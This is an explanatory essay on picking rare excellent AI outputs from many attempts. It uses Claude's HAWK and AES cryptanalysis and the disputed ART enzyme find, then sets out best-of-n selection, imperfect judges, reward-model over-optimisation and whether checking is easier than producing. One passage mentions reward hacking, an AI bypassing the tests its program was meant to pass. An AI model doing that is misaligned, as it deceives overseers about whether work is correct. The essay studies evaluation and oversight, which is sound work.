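# Recognising rare excellent work by AI systems in research and code

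## What counts as an excellent output, and who judges it

AI systems built on large language models can attempt the same task thousands of times, whether the task is proving a lemma, writing a program or drafting a paper. Most attempts are at about the system's usual level. An *excellent output* is a rare attempt that is far better, either because it is correct, new and important or because it does much better on some stated measure, such as running time. An *evaluator* is a person, a program such as a proof checker, or another AI model that judges the output. Even an excellent proof is of little use until an evaluator can pick it out from the other attempts.

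### Two AI results from 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for showing that a message comes from its stated sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK's designers, including Leo Ducas and other researchers in the Netherlands, built it to withstand future quantum computers. They entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A team of Claude agents had found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000, with occasional direction from one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

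HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of the scheme, HAWK-256, the symmetry cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after the attack was published, according to DoNews' *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*. Anthropic had sent them the attack before publication, in June.

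The second result is in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and noticed a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template) beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules during an infection, so they presumably have a function, but Anthropic still described it as unknown when it revised the announcement on 28 October.

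By then, people were also disputing who had found ART (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN (also quoted in Recul, 2026, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people steered the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. His work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's.

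### Correct, new, important, better

One company produced both results within two months, but only one was quickly accepted. Asking whether each result is correct, new, important, and better than the alternatives helps explain why.

Evaluators can sometimes settle whether work is correct by running it. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time of Anthropic's released HAWK-256 code as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. An evaluator can generate a key pair, give the program the public key and see whether it recovers the secret key. On the same day, Anthropic published another attack that cannot be checked by running it. The attack targets a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. It requires encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which is far from practical, so evaluators have to check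 the argument instead. Claude took a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

Whether a result is new depends on what other people already know, so the output alone can't establish it. In HAWK's case, the gap was documented. Earlier work had proved that an efficiently found symmetry of this type would permit an attack, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. In ART's case, earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and Anthropic claims to be first only on the repeats and the partner gene. A careful search of the published literature could support that claim and still miss a dissertation draft on a private account. If Mestre is right, ART had already been discovered but was new to the literature.

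A result is important if it changes what other people do or can find out. NIST had largely settled the importance of the HAWK result in advance, because its competition exists to expose weak candidates before anyone deploys them. A decision about a standard had to change, though no software in use did. No such decision depended on ART. Anthropic points out that CRISPR also first came to notice as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. That is a good reason to keep studying ART, but it is weak evidence that ART matters, because the comparison leaves out all the oddities that came to nothing. The outside scientists whom Recul quotes expressed both interest and caution. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota noted that it demonstrates neither gene editing nor a mechanism.

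To judge whether a piece of work is better than the alternatives, an evaluator needs a measure and something to compare it with. The HAWK attack has both, in the figures 2^38 and 2^64. So does the AES attack, which is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, depending on how one measures running time. ART has neither, because the enzyme's function is unknown and evaluators can't compare its performance with another enzyme's. For much everyday programming, only this comparison matters, since a faster sorting routine is worth having even if the idea behind it is old.

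An output can meet some standards of excellence and not others. The AES attack seems to be correct, new and much faster than its rivals, but it has no practical bearing on the full cipher. Evaluators, too, may cover only some of these standards. A program that tests whether the HAWK attack recovers a key checks the attack's correctness almost perfectly, but it can't measure whether anyone cares about HAWK.

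### Why a few outputs matter more than the average

In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei argues that a research career is measured by "the best five works" rather than the average, so a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years. Wei, an AI researcher, writes from experience and offers no data. He says the idea does not apply to a football defender, who can lose the whole match with one mistake and so needs to have no weaknesses. Writing code for a payment system is probably more like defending than research, and a method that produces one brilliant program among many faulty ones is worth much less there unless the brilliant one can be selected very reliably.

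Wei's picture also depends on failures doing little harm. That is reasonable for a person with a few projects a year, who usually notices which ones failed. It becomes doubtful when an AI system makes the attempts and people have to sort them, because more of the hard part of research then moves from producing results to selecting them. At the pace of the AES result, fifty results of similar difficulty would occupy those two researchers for about four years. Specialists would be faster, but they are scarce. Anthropic predicts that human researchers may become the bottleneck in checking AI-produced research for validity, novelty and utility, which are nearly the same as the first three questions above.

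### Producing many outputs and keeping one

The simplest way to make use of many attempts is *best-of-n selection*. The system produces n outputs, the evaluator scores each one, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. For this to work, at least one output has to be good, and the chance of that, called *coverage*, rises with n. The evaluator also has to score a good output above all the bad ones, and a larger n means more bad outputs that it could score too highly.

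The search that turned up ART had several stages of this type. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a survey across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read. Conventional search software sorts genes by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses anything unusual outside those features, and experts have had to check the results by eye. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could do some of that checking, and their transcripts show that Claude noticed ART's repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly.

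Precision and recall measure how well an evaluator selects excellent outputs. Suppose a system writes 1,000 programs for one task and ten of them are excellent. The *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are excellent, is 1%. Suppose the evaluator accepts 20 programs, including eight of the excellent ones. Its *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are excellent, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its *recall*, the share of excellent outputs that it accepted, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The other twelve accepted programs are *false acceptances*. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because an evaluator that rejected every program would be right 99% of the time.

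Low precision is easier to notice than low recall. People can study the 20 enzyme reports and see which were worth writing. To measure recall, they would also have to check the 3,480 candidate systems that the agents set aside. The HAWK attack was nearly missed in this way. Two agents were investigating its key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to exploit it.

Evaluators can seldom measure quality directly, so they use a *proxy score*, a measurable substitute such as the share of tests that a program passes. Developers can also train a *reward model*, an AI model that gives scores, for example by using pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. They then use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. The reliability of the scores depends on the *training distribution*, the range of examples that the reward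 model learned from. If it learned only from students' exam solutions, its score for a research proof may mean very little. Scores for excellent outputs may be unreliable for the same reason, since such outputs are rare and an evaluator will have seen few or none.

### Judging the output and judging the process

In an essay on automating AI alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate whether an output has a given property. Evaluation is *output-focused* to the extent that it examines the output itself, and *process-focused* to the extent that it examines the process that produced it. In his example, the output is a string theory textbook and the property is accuracy. A physicist could check the derivations, but most other people would have to go by who wrote the book.

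Real evaluation usually mixes the two. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper tends to have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, in which case evaluators would have to rely more on inspecting the output. Inspection can fail in at least two ways. In *reward hacking*, the AI system cheats to get a good evaluation, for instance by bypassing the tests its program was supposed to pass. In what he calls *cluelessness*, the evaluator cannot tell what to think of the output.

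The HAWK attack needed hardly any evaluation of its process, because running the code shows whether it recovers keys. But much of the argument over ART is about process. Yoon and colleagues use session transcripts to show that Claude spotted the repeats. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin replied, in effect, that experts had orchestrated the work, noting that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The experts' role affects how much credit the agents deserve and whether a similar search would succeed without such people, but not what ART does.

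Guessing whether a human or a machine wrote something gives no information about its quality. A proof, for example, is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. People also guess badly. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy mostly clustered around chance. Only 2 of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%, although twelve of the studies had fewer than 25 raters, which would make a modest real ability hard to detect. Better detection would not help much with selection anyway. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but this did not show which applicants were good. The review's more useful finding is that evaluators often mistook AI-generated documents for human work and also judged them to be of better quality. Ramos concludes that polished writing is a poor sign of substance,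 and an evaluator who relies on polish will wrongly accept some work, whoever wrote it.

The value of thousands of cheap attempts depends on three things. The first is whether evaluators can tell the few excellent outputs from the many that only look good. The second is whether anyone can specify quality in advance when the training data contain no example of it. NIST's competition did something like this for HAWK, but ART had no equivalent. The third is whether checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. It was for HAWK, but the AES attack took longer to check than to find.

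## Picking the best of many attempts with an imperfect judge

An evaluator that is right about nearly every output can still be wrong about most of the outputs it accepts. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, five of them excellent, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the excellent ones and 5% of the rest. On average it accepts 4.5 excellent outputs and about 50 others, so only about 8% of the outputs it accepts are excellent, even though it judges 95% of all outputs correctly. Its precision is low because ordinary outputs outnumber excellent ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly accepting 5% of them produces about ten times as many false positives as there are excellent outputs.

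### Second opinions

The same calculation is easier to apply to other cases when written in odds. Before evaluation, the odds that an output is excellent are 1 to 199. Acceptance multiplies these odds by the ratio of the acceptance rate for excellent outputs to the rate for the others, 90% / 5% = 18, which gives 18 to 199, or about 8%. For at least half of the accepted outputs to be excellent, this ratio must be at least as large as the initial odds against an output being excellent. If one output in a thousand is excellent, even an evaluator that accepts every excellent output must accept no more than about one in a thousand of the others to meet that standard.

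Suppose a second evaluator with the same error rates must also accept the output. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 199, and precision rises to about 62%. A third such evaluator would raise precision to about 97%. But recall falls from 90% to 81% with the second evaluator and to 73% with the third, because each one rejects some excellent outputs.

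A second evaluator that makes the same errors as the first accepts the same 54 or so outputs and adds nothing. Even partly shared errors can remove most of the benefit. If half of the ordinary outputs that fool one evaluator also fool the other, precision after both have voted is only about 14%.

### Trying again until a test passes

Programmers often use an imperfect test by generating attempts until one passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of right attempts that pass the test, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that pass. An attempt is then right and passes with probability p·TPR, is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·FPR, and otherwise fails, in which case the system tries again. Failed attempts leave the odds for the next one unchanged. So whether the test first passes on attempt 3 or attempt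 3,000, the chance that the passing attempt is right is

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

With p = 1%, TPR = 100% and FPR = 2%, an attempt that passes the judge has about a 34% chance of being right. If the user allows at most n attempts, the chance of ending up with a right one is that 34% multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for a system that makes all n attempts and picks at random among those that pass.

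| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right (coverage) | The user ends up with a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

With ten attempts, the flaws in the test hardly matter. With 1,000, the system has almost certainly produced a right answer, but the user still gets a wrong one two times out of three. More attempts won't improve those odds, but cutting the test's false positive rate to 0.2% raises the user's maximum chance of getting a right answer to about 83%. A proof checker has a false positive rate of practically zero, so it has no such limit.

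Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They had models generate programs until one passed the original tests, then checked the passing programs against much longer test suites. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some weak models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, so they could not have matched it however many attempts they made.

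Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for false acceptances. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the late passes come mostly from hard tasks, where p is small and the ceiling is low. The formula alone doesn't predict this, since it describes a single task, where the ratio of right to wrong acceptances stays the same however many attempts are made. The study's models are old and its problems are now easy, but the argument requires only a test with a false positive rate above zero.

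A stronger model raises p, but it may also raise the FPR. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because the two shares have different denominators. Strong models write fewer wrong programs, but their wrong programs are closer to correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, those FPRs give ceilings of about 88% and 97%, so the strong model is still the safer choice. But a developer can't assume that a test's FPR measured on an older model will hold for a newer one.

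### Keeping the highest score

Best-of-n selection needs a score instead of a pass or fail. In the simplest model, quality and score are both normally distributed, with a correlation of r. If each is measured in standard deviations above its average, an output that scores s has an expected quality of r·s. The highest-scoring of n outputs therefore has an expected quality of r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

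At r = 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 attempts has an expected quality of 1.62. With a perfect judge, about 12 attempts would give the same result. At r = 0.9, 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 340 with a perfect judge. Because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of attempts, improving the judge often helps more than adding attempts. For example, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as going from 1,000 attempts to more than 10,000.

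Someone looking for excellent outputs may care more about the chance that the winner is excellent than about its expected quality. If excellent means the top 0.5%, the winner of 1,000 attempts at r = 0.5 is excellent about 14% of the time. That is 28 times the rate from picking at random, but most winners are still good rather than excellent.

### The optimizer's curse

In this model the winner's score is 3.24 and its expected quality is 1.62, so a user who takes the score at face value will tend to overestimate its quality. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because options with lucky errors are more likely to be chosen. For example, if three options have equal value and each is estimated with an error of one standard deviation, the highest estimate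 is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

The overshoot shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they traced the mistake to an error in their simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

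Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the usual value of options of that type, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. In the normal model this amounts to multiplying the score by r. The user then knows what to expect, but the correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others, for example when one program has run on ten test inputs and its rival on a thousand.

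Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of tasks and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the results on 600 tasks that the system never used for selection. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

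After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so the selection step mostly chose among harmful changes. Over a whole run, none of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. The practical advice for anyone reporting the best of many attempts is to evaluate the winner again on material that wasn't used to choose it.

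### When a very high score is probably a mistake

Under the normal model, selection gets less efficient as n grows but never does harm. This result depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. An output with an extremely high score either is extremely good or had its score raised by an extremely large error. If errors follow the normal distribution, each further unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so high quality is a good explanation. If errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so, a slightly larger error is almost as likely, and the score no longer separates good outputs from lucky ones.

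Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have heavy tails and quality has sufficiently lighter ones, raising the score that an output must reach eventually brings its expected quality back down to the average of all outputs. With light-tailed errors and no upper limit on quality, expected quality rises without bound. They were mainly concerned with training a model against a flawed score, but these theorems are about selection without training. The two reward models they sampled looked light-tailed, which they took as encouraging but not conclusive.

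Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the matching result for best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit:

- With normal errors, the winner's expected quality climbs towards the limit.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off below the limit.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then sinks back to the average. This is *over-optimisation*, pushing a proxy score so hard that true quality stops rising or falls.

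When scores correlate better with quality, it takes more attempts before quality starts to fall, but it still falls. Even normally distributed errors can lower quality if they vary most on the worst outputs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, more attempts lowered quality even though the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Ranking accuracy is an average over all outputs, but best-of-n selection picks only the one with the highest score. With 64 attempts, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores.

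Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same danger as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average (mean μc against μw) but wrong answers' scores vary more (standard deviation σw against σc), with both groups normally distributed. Selection then helps at first and fails at large n. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

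n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The crossover point n* is very sensitive to small differences in spread. If the means are one unit apart and σc = 1, it comes at about 7 attempts for σw = 1.5, about 260 for σw = 1.3 and over 250,000 for σw = 1.2. An estimate of n* from a few dozen scores will therefore be very rough.

Studies of real reward models differ on how often selection backfires. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers per problem and found that wrong answers' scores often varied more than right answers' scores, and they suggest that selection may often backfire. Gui and colleagues found failures to be rare. Of the 65 combinations of task type and reward model they examined, only six had a smaller proportion of right answers in the top-scoring eighth than in the whole pool, all of them in code generation. With three of those reward models, selection lowered accuracy from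 the second attempt on, and by 32 attempts accuracy had fallen by between 8 and 17 percentage points.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given that Gui and colleagues' pools held only 32 answers per problem. They show that a fault in the judge confined to the top 1/n of scores is invisible until someone draws about n attempts. Anyone looking for a one-in-a-thousand output has to draw thousands of attempts and rely on a part of the score range that a test with 32 answers never reached.

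### Right answers that nobody selects

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the gap between producing a right answer and picking it out. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered 128 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH collection up to 10,000 times each. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, called coverage, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The share for which the best selection method picked a correct answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods tested included majority voting and reward models.

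Majority voting is a bad way to find rare work because it returns whatever the model produces most often. If the model gets a problem right in one of every hundred attempts and makes the same mistake in thirty, the mistake is more likely to win than the correct answer, however many attempts are sampled.

Brown and colleagues got much better results where programs could check the answers. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real software faults with tests for each repair. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The 56% counts every repair that passed the tests, including any that were wrong.

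### Errors that evaluators share

The calculations at the start of this section suggest that adding evaluators can make precision high enough, but this works only to the extent that their errors are independent. Iyengar measured that independence using eight AI judges' verdicts on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, the judges accepted about half of all wrong answers. If eight judges with that error rate made independent errors, at least six would accept only about 15% of the wrong answers.

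Iyengar's model gives each answer its own probability of acceptance, which stays fixed however often the system asks. Taking the majority of many verdicts pushes answers with a probability above one half towards certain acceptance, and answers below one half towards certain rejection. This amplifies whatever most judges already believe. Write T for the share of right answers that the majority accepts and F for the share of wrong ones. Going from one verdict to nine lowers the ceiling on precision exactly when

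F₉ / F₁ > T₉ / T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

On MATH-500, F rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and T rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. Because F rose by the larger factor, eight extra verdicts made accepted answers slightly less reliable by these pooled figures. The average per-problem ceiling hardly changed, and the share of problems answered correctly changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, too little to justify paying for the extra verdicts.

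On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%. This increased the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Wrong answers that nearly every judge accepts were common in the mathematics problems and evidently less common in the science questions, a difference that the judges' average accuracy would not have shown.

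The models that write the answers also share weaknesses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts give 61% coverage, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, mostly fails on the same ones. Mixing the two models' attempts added 1.6 points of coverage, compared with the roughly five points expected if they failed independently.

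### What better use of weak evaluators recovers

The most hopeful result comes from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Weaver, combines dozens of reward models and AI judges, none of them very reliable, and gives the better ones more weight. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver picked a correct one 87.7% of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the level of o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained specially for reasoning. Across the paper's tests, Weaver beat majority voting by 13.5% and an unweighted average of the same scores by 17.1%. A much smaller model trained to imitate the combined score kept 98.7% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computing.

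Good weights are hard to find. Saad-Falcon and colleagues could learn them from a full set of labelled answers, but when they used labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average. Weaver largely avoids labels by using how often the judges agree. If judges err independently, the rate at which any two of them agree depends only on their error rates and the base rate of correct answers. With enough pairs, the method can solve for each judge's accuracy without knowing which answers are right. Its weak point is the assumption of independence, because two judges that make the same mistakes agree more often, and Weaver would then overestimate their accuracy.

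When Iyengar tested Weaver's combined score on its own published data, picking the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, where repeated verdicts had been useless. That was well above the roughly 81% he got from the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, where repeated verdicts had helped, the combined score gave only about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from asking one judge once. This difference between the benchmarks would have been hard to predict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues do report gains on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA questions, though with a different Llama model writing the answers.

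Another advantage of scores over pass-or-fail tests is that a developer can move the threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a stronger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a weaker one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. A threshold can also be too strict when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults, an agent that made one attempt per fault repaired 32.5% of them. Discarding every repair that an AI judge scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because it removed good repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring repair did better than any fixed threshold.

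Iyengar advises labelling a small pilot sample and using it to decide how many attempts to make and how much to spend on checking them. On problems outside the pilot, plans made this way came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case.

A pilot works well when right answers are common, as they are on most of these benchmarks, but it is much less informative when they are rare. If 0.5% of outputs are excellent, a random sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing none, in which case the developer learns nothing about how the evaluator treats them. False acceptances are just as hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an evaluator accepts fewer than one in a thousand ordinary outputs, a developer has to examine about 3,000 of them and find no false acceptance. Checking that many would take an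 afternoon if a program could do it, but about 250 years if each output took as long to check as the AES attack did.

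## When checking an output is easier than producing it

Selecting from thousands of outputs is practical only if checking each one takes far less effort than producing it. Many AI researchers think it usually does. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher who doubts that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment.

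Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that checking work is easier than producing it in many fields. Leike, then at OpenAI, points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If those judgements were worthless, he argues, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest. He also gives exceptions, such as that it is easier to sign one's name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

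When Leike brought up signatures again in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round. They are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. HAWK is one such scheme, and its designers had to build in the easy check deliberately. So two tasks with the same name can differ in whether checking is easier than producing.

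### NP and certificates

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim. Suppose a driver has to visit 50 towns and return home, and asks whether any round trip is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Finding one may take a long search. But given a route, the driver only has to confirm that it visits every town and add up the distances. The route is a *certificate*, which is extra material supplied with an answer to make it quick to check.

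NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have certificates of this kind. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a checking program V such that, for every input x,

the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a certificate c for which V(x, c) accepts.

The certificate c must be short and V must be fast, meaning that the length of c and the running time of V grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. NP includes the class P, which contains the problems that a program can solve that fast without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP cannot be solved that fast, but nobody has proved it.

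Leike cites this as the formal case of his claim, but it supports the claim less than it seems to. NP by definition contains only problems whose yes answers are quick to check, so P ≠ NP would mean that some easily checked problems are hard to solve. It would not show how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check. It also concerns only the worst case, and a hard problem may have many easy instances. The definition of NP also guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. If no round trip under 1,000 kilometres exists, there may be no short way to prove that to the driver.

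### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives a counterexample to the general claim that checking an output is easier than producing it. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the author needs only one halting program, of any sort, while the checker has to handle every program that anyone could write. The imbalance disappears if both face the same question. Anyone with a method for answering a yes-or-no question can check a claimed answer by ignoring the certificate and running the method, so checking never has to be harder than solving.

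In practice an evaluator judges one particular output and can reject it if it is too hard to check. Suppose someone asks for a halting program and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can ask for a different program, or for a proof that this one stops, instead of working out for themselves whether arithmetic is consistent. Every halting program has such a proof, since a complete record of its run is one, though the record may be far too long to read. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a pile of sand is over six inches tall if its height is 6.0000001 inches, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

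Sending back unclear work does little harm when a clear piece of work would be just as good, as with the sand. But when the aim is to find something exceptional, an evaluator who accepts only what is obvious will lose some of the work they were looking for, because a proof or design can be hard to follow when it is new. Sending back unclear work also doesn't catch an output that looks clear but has a hidden flaw. Wentworth's main worry is a producer that searches for such outputs.

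### Choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth's other example, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is the ordinary objects in his house, such as his keyboard, desk, water bottle and flip-flops. He predicts that studying any one of them closely would usually reveal faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He bought them anyway because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

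In the discussion underneath, he applies this to buying a refrigerator. He can't write a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A formal proof wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

One respondent accepts the example but denies that it has much to do with NP. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every possibility and counting the ones that work. No one can describe even a slow procedure for finding "the best refrigerator for me". Wentworth lacks a criterion for scoring refrigerators, and more computing power wouldn't give him one. If he could write one down as a function, he could easily score every model in the shop and take the highest.

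Another reply is that Wentworth argues against the claim that checking is easy, whereas Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than producing. The faults that a buyer overlooks in a refrigerator count against Christiano only if the buyer could have built a better one with less effort than it takes to notice them. One commenter adds that buyers have far less time than manufacturers, and that a purchase can leave them better off without being the best available.

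This seems right for refrigerators, since most people only want a decent one. Someone who wants the best of 1,000 research proposals is closer to Wentworth's position, because an overlooked fault may be the only difference between the best proposal and an ordinary one.

Wentworth's list also includes a biology paper about the role of the protein FoxO in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its main result is right. Somebody has to check that in the laboratory, which may take as much work as the original experiment.

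### A valid answer and the best answer

The driver who wanted a trip under 1,000 kilometres could check the answer quickly, because a route is proof that a trip of its length exists. If they ask for the shortest trip of all, confirming the answer means ruling out every alternative. A single shorter route is enough to refute it.

With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need nearly two years. Real algorithms don't need to check every trip. They often prove a lower bound on the length of any route, and a route that matches the bound must be the shortest. But nobody knows how to provide a short, quickly checked proof of this type in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that it is possible.

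Claims about excellent work can be of either type. The HAWK attack only had to beat the attacks already known. An even faster one may exist, but nobody needed to know that before withdrawing the scheme. HAWK's designers had been in a harder position, because they needed to be right that no attack was better than the ones they had allowed for. Two years of expert review found no better attack, but that did not show that none existed. A claim to novelty has the same weakness, since a single earlier paper can refute it.

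To recognise an output that is far better than an AI system's usual work, a user needs a measure of quality and some of the usual work to compare it with. They don't need a proof that nothing better is possible. If a system's programs normally take ten seconds and a correct one takes two, the user has found something valuable without knowing the fastest possible time. Deciding whether to stop searching is harder, because without a lower bound on the running time, they can't tell whether two seconds is close to the limit or whether another 1,000 attempts would halve the time.

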